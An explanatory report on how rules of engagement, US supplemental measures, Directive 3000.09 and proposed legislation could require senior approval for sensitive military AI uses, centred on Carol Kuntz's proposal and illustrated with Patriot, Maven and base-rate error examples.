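# Sensitive military uses of AI and senior approval in rules of engagement

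## Rules of engagement and the points at which a use of AI can be approved

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where, against whom and how armed forces may use force. A competent authority (a government, defence minister or military commander) issues them, and they bind everyone below it in the chain of command. Some actions require approval from senior leaders. The captain of an American warship may fire on an attacker without seeking approval, but only the defence secretary may approve an operation to intercept shipping.

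Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, recommend attacks and, in some weapons, carry them out. In 2025 Carol Kuntz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, proposed adding the most sensitive of these uses to the reserved permissions in the rules of engagement, so that the defence secretary (called the Secretary of War in US documents of 2026) would have to approve them before each operation. Judging this proposal requires knowing how reserved permissions work today and at what other stages in a weapon's life someone can refuse to approve it.

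### What the rules are and what they are not

The law of war comes from treaties and custom, and a government cannot waive it for its own forces. Two of its duties come up constantly in arguments about AI. Distinction requires forces to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders must also take feasible precautions, and a state must review a new weapon for legality before using it, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out for defence organisations.

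Rules of engagement operate within these limits, so they may be stricter than the law but never looser. A bridge that carries enemy tanks is normally a lawful target, but a government that wants the bridge intact after the war can put it off limits. According to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for US military lawyers, governments also use the rules to withhold a weapon because of how its use would look abroad, or to keep a small clash from escalating. Commanders are responsible for the rules, which lawyers help to draft.

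An order tells a unit what to do, such as take a hill by dawn. Rules of engagement set what force the unit may use in doing so and leave the method to the commander. For this reason, *Rules of Engagement*, a textbook chapter from the US Military Academy, describes them as not tactical in nature. However, the rules often reach a force inside an execution order or an operational plan, as Vestner (2023) points out in *From Strategy to Orders*. Vestner, a researcher at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, also distinguishes the rules from targeting directives, which cover such things as limiting harm to civilians, and tactical directives, which regulate one type of mission or one weapon. Few soldiers read any of these documents in full, and many carry a card with a simplified version.

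Approval of a single target is narrower still. The rules may allow attacks on enemy air defences, but somebody has to decide whether to hit a particular radar next to a block of flats on a particular night. Rules of engagement can specify the level of command that makes that decision.

### How the American system works

US forces follow the Standing Rules of Engagement, a permanent text contained in Instruction 3121.01B of June 2005. The defence secretary approves it, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, issues it. It was still current when the handbook came out in 2020. Much of it is secret, but the US Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. That copy shows who may approve an action even where the action itself is redacted.

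By default, a commander outside US territory may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs approval from the defence secretary or a combatant commander (the four-star officer in charge of a region or function), or a measure in force restricts it. The same instruction has separate rules for most operations inside the United States, where any weapon or tactic the rules do not list needs the secretary's consent. The overseas default matters more for AI. Once a unit has a lawful weapon that contains an algorithm, it needs no further approval to use it abroad unless someone has reserved the decision or restricted the weapon's use.

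A supplemental measure is a numbered permission or limit that adapts the standing rules to a mission, and it is the tool for reserving or restricting actions. Its number shows who controls the measure.

| Measures | Who controls them | Examples in the released text |
|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | The defence secretary | 009: protect and evacuate chosen foreign nationals |
| 100–199 | Combatant commanders, unless the secretary withholds the power | 110: use riot control agents |
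| 200–699 | Subordinate commanders, unless a higher authority withholds the power | 257: stay a set distance from a coast |

According to the *Operational Law Handbook*, measures in the upper two groups generally permit actions that are otherwise prohibited, while those in the lowest group restrict actions that are otherwise allowed.

Other passages in the instruction require commanders to get the secretary's consent to accompany police on counterdrug operations abroad, to disrupt foreign navigation devices in peacetime, and to use e-mail or web pages for psychological operations. The last requirement covers a technology regardless of the message sent with it, as a rule on AI roughly would. Measure 023, which is on the secretary's list, lets combatant commanders approve the material for psychological operations within restrictions that the secretary writes in. The existing scheme therefore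 already gives the secretary a way to delegate a reserved power. Numbers 024 to 099 were spare in 2005, so a measure on AI would have fitted into that scheme.

A request begins during planning, when the operations staff and a military lawyer read the standing rules and the measures already in force, then check each candidate plan for permissions reserved to a higher headquarters. They also work out what happens to the plan if the request is denied. The commander then sends a message up the chain of command with the measure's number and the reason for requesting it. In one of the instruction's samples, a task force cites a high rate of indiscriminate crime in its area and asks its combatant commander for measure 110, so that it can use riot control agents, including cayenne pepper spray, to protect its people and buildings. If the measure needs the secretary's approval, the combatant commander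 forwards the request through the Chairman. Approval comes as a numbered authorisation, with any conditions the approving authority sets. The released text sets no deadline and calls only for a "timely, efficient staff process".

Tightening the rules is easier than loosening them, because commanders at every level may restrict what the secretary has approved, provided they notify the secretary as soon as practicable. Combatant commanders must also report the measures they authorize themselves. The secretary therefore learns of many decisions that commanders have made, which is less work than approving each one.

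### Self-defence

Under the standing rules, unit commanders always keep the right and duty to defend their unit, and none of these measures limits that right. The right and duty arise when someone commits a hostile act, such as an attack, or demonstrates hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. Personnel at any level may judge whether force is imminent, which under the instruction "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". The unit may then use all necessary means available, but the force must be proportionate. Here, that means its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what a decisive response requires, which differs from the meaning of proportionality in the law of war.

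This general permission has limits. A commander may limit how individual members of a unit defend themselves. Defending foreign forces or foreign civilians, which the instruction calls collective self-defence, needs authority from the President or the secretary. Attacks on a force that the appropriate authority has declared hostile are not self-defence, because US units may attack its members for belonging to it, without waiting for a hostile act.

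If the secretary used a supplemental measure to reserve approval of a certain use of algorithms, the reservation would cover missions but would not stop a unit from using the same algorithm to defend itself. The *Operational Law Handbook* acknowledges that the line between mission and self-defence is not always clear, so a unit could claim self-defence to avoid asking for approval.

### NATO's procedure

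NATO uses a similar exchange of requests and authorisations. The governing document is MC 0362/2, which *AJP-3*, the alliance's doctrine for operations, lists among its references. The North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat and decisions need consensus, approves the rules for an operation. A commander who needs additional rules sends a request up to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who takes it to the council. The council's authorisation comes back down the same chain. Each commander issues an implementing message to the units below, sometimes withholding part of what the council has granted. Member states can add restrictions for their own troops. They also differ over what self-defence covers, and US troops in a multinational force follow the US definition. A public handbook of 2009, prepared by Commander Alan Cole of the Royal Navy and colleagues at Sanremo in Italy,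 gives all countries a common reference for drafting rules of engagement.

### Kinds of system

An algorithm that recognises drones is a convenient example because engineers can build it into every relevant kind of system. Suppose a base has cameras and radar, and the algorithm labels each flying object as an attack drone, another aircraft or a bird.

If the label appears on a screen and a person decides what to do and aims the gun, the algorithm is part of a decision-support system, which is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to decide on. If the operator picks one drone on the screen and an interceptor uses the algorithm to home in on it, the interceptor is a semi-autonomous weapon, because it engages only what a person has selected. If the gun chooses drones and fires on them by itself while an operator watches and can stop it, it is a supervised autonomous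 weapon. If the operator cannot step in, it is an unsupervised autonomous weapon.

These terms come from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Vestner (2021) lists the directive's three categories in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls this the most commonly cited definition, but notes that no definition is universally accepted and that most writers treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Real systems have widely varying degrees of autonomy. The examples in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024) include Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that support targeting decisions, and the LRASM, an American anti-ship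 missile that can reportedly select and engage targets by itself.

In the drone example, the algorithm stays the same, but the equipment around it and the person's role change. A rule that named only the algorithm would therefore miss most of what an approving authority cares about.

### Four points of approval

Governments have long had ways to control the development, purchase and use of weapons, as Persi Paoli and Afina note in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025). This section splits "use" in two, because approving an operation and approving a strike are different decisions. The drone algorithm can therefore be refused at four points: development, purchase, approval of the operation and approval of the strike.

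Before development, officials decide whether to fund a system and what it should do. They can still choose, at little expense, between a system that shows an alert on a screen and a gun that fires by itself. But the algorithm does not exist yet, so they must judge it from a design and promised performance, without error rates. Senior Pentagon officials must review certain autonomous weapons at this stage and again before fielding.

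Before a system is fielded, meaning before units receive it, lawyers carry out the legal review that a new weapon requires, and officials decide whether the system is good enough to issue. At this stage they have test results, which might show, for example, that the algorithm did well at a desert range in clear weather against the drones the testers had available. The officials' approval may last for years and cover places that nobody considered when they gave it.

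Then a force takes the system to a particular war. The base is now on a humid coast, a civilian airport lies ten kilometres away, and local farmers fly small drones that look much like the enemy's. An authority can know all of this before the operation and act on it, for instance by allowing the screen alert but forbidding automatic fire, or by allowing automatic fire only over the water. Rules of engagement set such limits at this point, which is also where Kuntz's proposal applies. Under the American default, however, nobody has to make such a decision unless someone has reserved it, so the fielding approval carries over even though the system was tested in the desert.

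The last point at which a use of AI can be approved is just before a strike on a single object. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers three kilometres in 72 seconds. The standing rules list what to weigh before firing on an airborne object in self-defence: difficulty in identifying it, nearby civilian aircraft, the possibility of a defector who needs safe passage, a crew that is lost or in distress, or a hijacking, and whether the object is a crewed aircraft or a drone. The algorithm helps with identification but with little else on the list. The operator may have time to consider the other factors, but not to find out how often the algorithm mistakes a farmer's drone for an enemy's.

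An autonomous gun removes this last point of approval, because the weapon picks the targets once a person has switched it on. A supervising operator can interrupt it, but that is a weaker power than approval because the gun fires unless the operator acts in time. Any human judgment about killing, or about not firing at an airliner, therefore has to come earlier. This is the best reason to take approval before the operation seriously, but it does not by itself show that the defence secretary should be the one to give it.

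Under the self-defence rule, a reserved supplemental measure would not apply to the gun at the base, because there the gun protects the unit. The measure would apply if the same force mounted the algorithm on aircraft and sent them out to hunt enemy drones in flight, because that is a mission.

### What is public about AI in the rules, and what is secret

The released part of the American rules of engagement does not mention AI, which is unsurprising for a text from 2005. But censors removed most of the fourteen-page general list of supplemental measures, leaving little besides headings, spare numbers and measure 023. Combatant commanders keep the rules for their own regions on classified networks, and most rules for particular missions are not public either. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of this material contains instructions on AI.

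Directive 3000.09, which is public, requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement, according to the text that the think tank CNAS (2023) reproduces. The directive does not set out the rules of engagement themselves, so whoever writes them decides what they require of an algorithm.

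The open literature therefore consists of proposals for what such rules could contain. Vestner, writing for the Lieber Institute, thinks they are well suited to this purpose because they can be rewritten for each mission and can combine political, legal and military limits in one text. They could confine a system to a zone or a list of tasks, specify the form of human control, and require an operator to refer decisions to a superior when the system meets a situation it has not been tested for. They could also call for a new legal review if an algorithm develops new features.

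A group of legal, military and technical experts who met in The Hague in November 2024 were more doubtful about the traditional format. They asked whether numbered rules like those in the table above could carry instructions for AI, and concluded that the technology may need separate directives written for its context (Asser Institute, *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives*, 2025). The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a numbered measure can easily establish that a use needs the secretary's consent but has much less room for the conditions of that consent, such as the weather in which the drone algorithm still works.

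## The proposal that the defence secretary approve sensitive algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, Kuntz (2025) argues for more military AI, but wants the defence secretary to approve sensitive algorithms before they are used. Kuntz, who worked at the Defense Department for more than 30 years, worries that China now has the precision missiles and aircraft to attack American carriers, ports and airfields on a large scale, so the decisive battles of a war over Taiwan might end before most US forces arrived. She thinks AI could help stop an invasion in time, but that nobody can yet predict how well the algorithms would perform, and that officials should not authorise them without knowing what they are approving.

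Before an operation, a request for this approval would go through the department's top officials to the secretary. Kuntz expects these officials and their staffs to ask how well the algorithms work in general and are likely to work in this operation, what could go wrong, and whether using them could violate the law of war. They, rather than the secretary, would do much of the scrutiny.

Kuntz calls for a definition of "sensitive" in the body of the report but gives only a partial one, in an appendix. She counts time-sensitive targeting or firing algorithms as sensitive, whether or not a human is "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each engagement. She excludes algorithms in slower processes with several levels of review. That would presumably exclude software that searches millions of hours of video for possible roadside bombs, since analysts check what it finds before anyone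 treats it as a target. For other uses, she says only that someone should evaluate whether they are sensitive. She does not say how many minutes or hours count as "time-sensitive", although most of the definition depends on that term. She would bar generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, from sensitive uses for now.

### The sensor and firing network

Her main example is a sensor and firing network, an AI system that identifies enemy targets, assigns weapons to them and launches those weapons across a battlefield or a whole theatre of war. She explains why a military might want one with the example of the Fulda Gap, the part of Germany where NATO and Warsaw Pact armies faced each other during the Cold War. In her scenario, most of the NATO troops have gone home when Warsaw Pact tanks set out from barracks about 100 miles from the border, roughly the width of the Taiwan Strait. NATO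 could not move heavy forces there in time, but its missiles could stop the tanks if something found them all, matched a missile to each and fired before they crossed the border.

The network would do this in three stages. First, it identifies and confirms military targets. For each one, it records whether civilians are close by, whether the target is buried, whether it holds chemical weapons that an explosion would spread, and whether it is likely to drive away. Next, it assigns weapons from ships, aircraft and ground launchers, aiming for the greatest military effect within the law of war. For instance, it would assign a precision weapon to a target in a dense city. Finally, either a human operator fires the weapons or an algorithm fires them, following rules that people programmed into it earlier.

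Kuntz expects mistaken identity to cause most trouble in the first stage. Assigning weapons suits automation well if the data are good, but data go out of date. A target that was alone when the network confirmed it may have a group of travellers around it by the time of firing. Delay also gives mobile targets time to hide and the enemy time to shoot first, so two countries in a crisis could end up in a war that neither wants.

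The firing stage raises the old dispute about whether a person must approve each shot. Kuntz opposes making that a legal requirement because someone who is stressed, has seconds to decide and is inclined to trust the machine may exercise less real control than someone who worked out the conditions for firing well before the crisis. Her proposal would put that earlier decision into the rules of engagement.

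She found no sign in the public literature of a network on this scale. Her small-scale examples are Israel's Iron Dome and Ukrainian drones. Iron Dome tracks incoming missiles and launches interceptors at those heading for populated areas. When Russia jammed the link between the drones and their operators, the Ukrainians added an image recognition algorithm so that the drones could identify their targets and detonate without it.

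In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the reporter Katrina Manson describes the US military's Maven Smart System, decision-support software that combines about 179 streams of data, marks possible targets and is in use at every combatant command. In the targeting cycle she observed in 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of the six points where people had been present. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that a person still made the final decision to strike. Maven therefore does only part of the work of a full sensor and firing network, but it falls within Kuntz's definition of a sensitive use when it supports urgent strikes.

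### Accuracy, robustness and the missing tools

Accuracy is how often an algorithm is right in the conditions where it was tested. Robustness is how well that accuracy holds when the algorithm is later used in different conditions. Kuntz connects them to decisions at different levels. A soldier in the field needs to know about accuracy, meaning whether an algorithm will pick out enemy tanks, and only enemy tanks, in today's battle. Officials in a command centre or the White House Situation Room need to know about robustness because they are making decisions about a future battle.

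Kuntz gives the example of an accurate but not robust algorithm that finds Russian army camps in a forest. Its training pictures come from winter exercises, when the trees were bare and the army parked its equipment in plain view. The invasion comes in spring, when leaves and good camouflage hide the tanks, and the algorithm may no longer help. This is drift, a growing difference between the data an algorithm was trained on and the data it receives in use. An enemy can also create this difference deliberately. Kuntz imagines a missile that always feints to the right in peacetime, so that American software learns to expect that, and then feints to the left on the first day of the war.

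Many businesses measure how much new data differ from the training data, and some replace the oldest data on a schedule. Kuntz says some Defense Department programmes have excellent measures of their own, but she sees no sign of department-wide ones that would let an official predict an algorithm's performance in a coming operation. She wants chosen combatant commands and a reorganised Pentagon AI office to develop competing sets of tools, and the secretary to choose among them after a few years. Some tools would be numerical, and others would describe an algorithm's assumptions in plain terms so that units can study them in training and notice when one fails. Kuntz traces failures to the training data, the algorithm's mechanism and the way people interpret its output, so the tools have to deal with all three.

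Outsiders can only partly check this claim, because much of what the Pentagon knows about its weapons is secret, so the lack of published measures is weak evidence that none exist. If Kuntz is right, however, a secretary who had to approve an algorithm today would have little data on which to base the decision. Kuntz therefore says that algorithms that identify targets in a firing network should stay out of use until the tools exist.

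Kuntz also wants a targeting algorithm's confidence threshold to be "dialable". Recognition software typically gives each object a score and treats it as a target if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong targets but misses more real ones. Kuntz wants policymakers and commanders to raise it where soldiers and civilians mix, and to accept a lower but still demanding threshold where everyone present is military. Manson's sources in the US military similarly expect to take more risk with algorithms in a naval war, because a strike that misses at sea hits water rather than the civilians it would hit in a city.

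### The argument in four claims

Kuntz does not set out her case as a formal argument, but it comes down to four claims:

1. Some uses of algorithms can do grave harm quickly.
2. How often these algorithms go wrong depends on the particular operation.
3. A senior official should judge that risk.
4. The official can do so before time runs short.

The claim about a senior official concerns responsibility and expertise, and the claim about time depends on how fast a headquarters works. Both matter little unless the harm is real and varies between operations. If the harm were the same in every operation, a single approval when the weapon entered service would be enough.

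### Grave harm, done quickly

The best-documented case involves software older than the machine learning Kuntz has in mind. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents and killed three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary, found that the system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and another as a ballistic missile. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their operators had learned in training to trust the software. The batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

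Newer systems handle far more targets. Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026), which draws on Manson's reporting. The higher rate is about one target every 17 seconds. Processing a target does not mean striking it, but US Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, with Maven in use. If 1% of 5,000 daily targets were wrong, commanders would receive 50 wrong targets a day.

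People are supposed to catch these mistakes, but the pace makes that harder. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) recounts how one officer described rapidly agreeing with Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, adds to the problem. Kuntz cites an experiment in which a robot was showing people round a building when the fire alarm went off. The robot directed them to follow it into smoky corridors, and most did, although well-marked exits were right beside them.

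Some people who worked on Maven argue that algorithms would save lives. An American drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul, and one team member blamed the delay in putting AI on drones. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". These accounts are a good reason to consider the harm of withholding a useful algorithm. They do not refute the claim about grave harm, because a system can make fewer mistakes than people on average and still make a terrible one. A fault in shared software can also recur at every post that runs it until somebody notices, unlike a tired analyst's misreading of one screen.

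The claim therefore holds for algorithms that are used close to a decision to fire and leave little time for checking, which is roughly the group Kuntz identifies in the appendix. It would be hard to defend for military AI in general.

### Errors that depend on the operation

An algorithm can become less accurate in the conditions of a particular operation. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, and the Americans gathered new data and had companies retrain the models overnight. When the US military tried the technology on small drone boats, sea spray on the lens sometimes made the software lose track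 of a ship.

The results can also get worse when the algorithm performs exactly as it did in testing. For example, an algorithm might detect 95% of missile launchers, wrongly flag 1% of other vehicles, and be used in two areas with 10,000 vehicles each.

| | Area with 200 launchers | Area with 20 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 190 | 19 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 98 | about 100 |
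| All flags | 288 | about 119 |
| Share of flags that are right | 66% | 16% |

Two in three flags are right in the area with 200 launchers, but only about one in six is right in the area with 20. The number of correct flags falls by nine-tenths along with the number of launchers, while the number of mistaken flags barely changes because they come from ordinary traffic, which is almost equally heavy in both areas.

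The odds that a flag is right equal the ratio of launchers to other vehicles multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-flag rate. Testing can measure the ratio of the two rates, which here is 95 to 1. The ratio of launchers to other vehicles varies by area, and is 1 to 49 in one and 1 to 499 in the other. The odds are therefore about 2 to 1 in favour of the flag where launchers are common and about 5 to 1 against it where they are rare. The odds can also worsen during a successful campaign, because fewer launchers remain among the other vehicles. Once a force has destroyed 180 of 200 launchers, most of the vehicles flagged will be lorries.

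Military users have had to work with detections about as poor as this. According to Kraus, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its first deployment, in Somalia.

The rarity of real targets also mattered in the Patriot case. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation, which a heavy missile attack would require, was poorly suited to that war.

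Because of such incidents, the US Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode, though the system still has it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). The same rule applies to every operation. It would have been a good rule in Iraq in 2003, but could be a bad one in a war that opened with hundreds of missiles and almost no friendly aircraft in the sky.

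Engineers can reduce the share of false flags when targets are rare. If they cut the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% and kept the detection rate at 95%, about 66% of flags in the area with 20 launchers would again be correct, although a stricter setting on the same algorithm would also miss more launchers. Adding a different sensor could help more. If a heat sensor checked every flag, with the same error rates and errors unrelated to the camera's, about 18 of the 19 correct flags would pass and only one of the 100 false ones, so roughly 95% of the remaining flags would be correct. Kuntz expects algorithms trained on several kinds of sensor data to be both accurate and robust. But this calculation doesn't hold if the enemy builds decoys with warm engines, because these would fool both sensors.

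In one of Kuntz's cases, both sides drive Russian tanks. Better sensors do not help here, because an algorithm that matches shape, metal and heat could identify every Russian tank correctly and still direct fire at an ally. Before the operation, a staff officer with a list of the allies' equipment could spot the mistake of treating "Russian tank" as "enemy".

In another of her cases, an algorithm is in use on an isolated military base when pupils from a civilian school come to visit. Kuntz would let the commander on the spot raise the confidence threshold the algorithm must meet before it identifies a legitimate target. This would help if the algorithm might mistake a visitor for a soldier, but it would not protect a child standing next to a lorry that the algorithm has identified correctly. The issue then is proportionality, and the commander may have to call off the attack. The visit makes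 the same algorithm more dangerous for an afternoon, and a defence secretary who approved the operation weeks earlier could not have known about it.

Outdated information can do similar damage. According to the magazine Inside Story, an American strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 killed almost 200 people, including children, and reports suggest that US intelligence databases may have been out of date. The magazine's reviewer thinks AI targeting may well have worked as intended, so the strike is not evidence of an algorithm's error. But an accurate algorithm could cause the same kind of disaster if it used an old record of a building.

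### Whether testing before fielding would be enough

If conditions matter this much, the Pentagon could have engineers test a launcher detector in desert, jungle and snow, against camouflage and decoys, before issuing it. They could record its detection and false-flag rates in each condition. Any staff officer could then use those rates and an estimate of the number of launchers to work out what share of the flags would be right. The fielding approval could also include limits, such as a ban on use in jungle. Commanders would not need to ask Washington before each operation, and engineers would find faults on a test range before the detector was used in war.

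Such testing would resolve much of the uncertainty, and approval without it would be guesswork. But testers can only test for conditions they think of, and they could easily overlook a tank without a turret. Enemies also have good reason to act in ways the testers did not expect, and irregular tactics are by definition difficult to anticipate in training data, as IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* points out. The number of conditions to test is also growing, because armed forces are using modern AI in a wider range of operational contexts than earlier, more bounded autonomous systems, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026).

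When algorithms are retrained overnight, as in Ukraine, the version in use may not be the one engineers tested. This is as much a problem for Kuntz as for those who would rely on testing, because a secretary's approval of Monday's version gives little assurance about Thursday's.

The Patriot case shows that a known fault can also survive testing. The electronic system meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones performed very poorly in Iraq. The Defense Science Board was not surprised, because the same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and it could not understand why the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly. If senior officials had been required to consider what could go wrong shortly before the invasion began, they would have had one more chance to act, for example by giving operators more control or setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft,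 both of which the board later recommended. But they might also have left the fault unfixed, as others had before them.

Approval before an operation can add most to testing when important facts emerge after an algorithm is fielded but before the first shot. Planners then know the season and terrain, which tanks the allies drive, how heavy civilian traffic is and roughly how many launchers the enemy has. Only people on the spot can respond to facts that emerge later, such as which tanks have lost their turrets or when schoolchildren are visiting a base.

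## How existing rules single out AI uses for extra care

Kuntz leaves most of the definition of a sensitive use to others, who could build on existing tests. The Pentagon, the White House and several senators have written tests for which military AI needs senior attention, though they seldom use the word "sensitive". Some of these tests depend on what a machine can do without a person, and others on how much damage a failure could cause. Exemptions often affect which uses are covered as much as the tests do.

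### Weapons that choose their own targets

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, singles out weapons by what they do. Senior officials generally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, whether or not an operator supervises it. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill, the under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, give approval at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve the weapon before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must do so before fielding.

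Among other things, these officials check that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can meet this standard without controlling the weapon by hand. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom the commentary quotes, explains that it is enough to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The directive therefore depends on a judgment much like the one Kuntz wants the defence secretary to make, but leaves it to whichever commander deploys the weapon.

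Four classes of weapon need neither approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect staffed bases, or craft with people aboard, from attacks that arrive very fast or in great numbers, as long as they target equipment and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, again by targeting equipment
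- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment

The supervised gun that defends a base from drones would be exempt from senior review. A Patriot battery would probably be exempt too, if a military aircraft counts as equipment even with a crew inside. The exempt class would then include the best-documented case of deadly error by an automated weapon.

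The need for speed is a weak reason to exempt defensive weapons. Operators have no time to consult Washington about an incoming missile, but the two approvals come long before anyone fires one. A better reason is that armed forces have used such weapons for a narrow task for decades, though this reason is weaker when engineers add a new recognition algorithm to an old gun.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion has become very important as decision-support software has spread. Maven is not a weapon, so it needs neither approval, even when it is used for the urgent strikes that bring it within Kuntz's definition.

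When there is an urgent military need, the officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary to waive them. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, with an unclassified account of the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. An earlier act requires annual reports on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department still need not send an update when a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

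### A stricter version of the same test

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, would write a similar scheme into law. The same officials would jointly review a weapon at the same two points. They would have to verify that a "designated commander" keeps ultimate discretion, judgment and control over the use of force, a stricter standard than appropriate human judgment.

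The bill's definition of an autonomous weapon is also wider. The directive covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets, whereas the bill covers those that can "identify, select, or engage" them. The "or" means that a weapon system that only identifies targets would qualify. But the bill later exempts systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, along with everything that is not a weapon, so it probably wouldn't cover Maven either. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, attributes a gap in policy to this lack of agreement about what an autonomous weapon is.

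Schiff's bill keeps the exemption for defensive weapons but withdraws it if the weapon's firing zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials would then have to certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings. Whether the gun on the coast was exempt would depend largely on whether its zone reached the civilian airport. The test is sensible, but officials would have to apply it before fielding, when they may not know where units will take the gun. They could review every gun that might be used near a town, or approve it only for empty places and leave somebody else to enforce the limit.

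Another exemption covers defence against incoming munitions when there is no time to authorise each shot, but only if death or serious injury to any person is not reasonably foreseeable. It could cover a gun that shoots down rockets over the sea, but would be hard to claim for a battery under busy air routes.

### Uses that could do serious harm

A test based on what software does fails to cover software that gives bad advice to a person with a weapon, so other rules are based on consequences. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 on AI, with a framework that sorted uses into prohibited, high-impact and all others.

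Some of the prohibitions were absolute, such as the ban on removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Others set conditions, so agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with trained people overseeing it.

The framework classed a use as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to things such as national security, human rights or safety. It presumed that certain uses were high-impact, including using biometric data alone to identify people in real time for military action. For high-impact uses, agencies had to follow minimum practices, such as assessing the risks, testing the system and monitoring it in use. Each agency's chief AI officer could waive these practices in writing.

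The "principal basis" test is difficult to apply to targeting. A recommendation is one input among several if an officer looks at it for several minutes and checks other sources, but it is in effect the decision if the officer repeatedly presses "accept", as in Kraus's account of Maven. The same software could therefore be high-impact on one shift and not on the next, so officials classifying it in advance would have had to guess how carefully people would work.

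The question no longer has legal consequences, because President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its framework on 5 June 2026.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, remains in place, and dozens of countries have endorsed it. They agree that senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of military AI with "high-consequence applications". These applications are not limited to weapons, so the declaration extends senior oversight, at least in principle, to other software. But it does not define the phrase, name an official or require an approval, and it is not legally binding.

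### A list of high-consequence applications

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would give "high-consequence" a definite meaning in American law. The defence secretary would have to put these categories on a list:

- AI that selects targets for nuclear weapons or carries out their launch or detonation
- AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, including by combining intelligence or recommending targets
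- AI that supports cyber operations likely to have effects outside the department's own systems
- autonomous weapons, whether or not an operator supervises them
- AI that analyses people in the United States in certain ways

The secretary could add any other category that presents a material risk of, for example, death, unlawful force or "strategic surprise" if the system fails or someone misuses it.

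The second category matters most for Kuntz's proposal. It covers Maven regardless of whether Maven is a weapon or how fast its users work. It is also broader than Kuntz's definition because it includes slow processes. Software that searches video for roadside bombs would probably be on Gillibrand's list if its results fed into decisions to kill the people planting the bombs, even if analysts took a week to check each result.

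The bill also refers to time elsewhere, but not very consistently. The general definition of a high-consequence application mentions decision support in time-sensitive operations and mission-critical logistics, but neither is among the categories that the secretary must designate. An algorithm that urgently routes ammunition to ships would therefore meet the general definition but might not need approval.

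Before any application on the list could be deployed operationally, an official no lower than an under secretary or the Vice Chairman would have to determine in writing that it meets a set of requirements. These include realistic testing, a legal review, records for later investigation, procedures for shutting the system down and a plan for continuing the mission if the system fails. The department would also have to document the intended missions and environments, known limitations and assumptions, which is close to the information Kuntz thinks a secretary would need.

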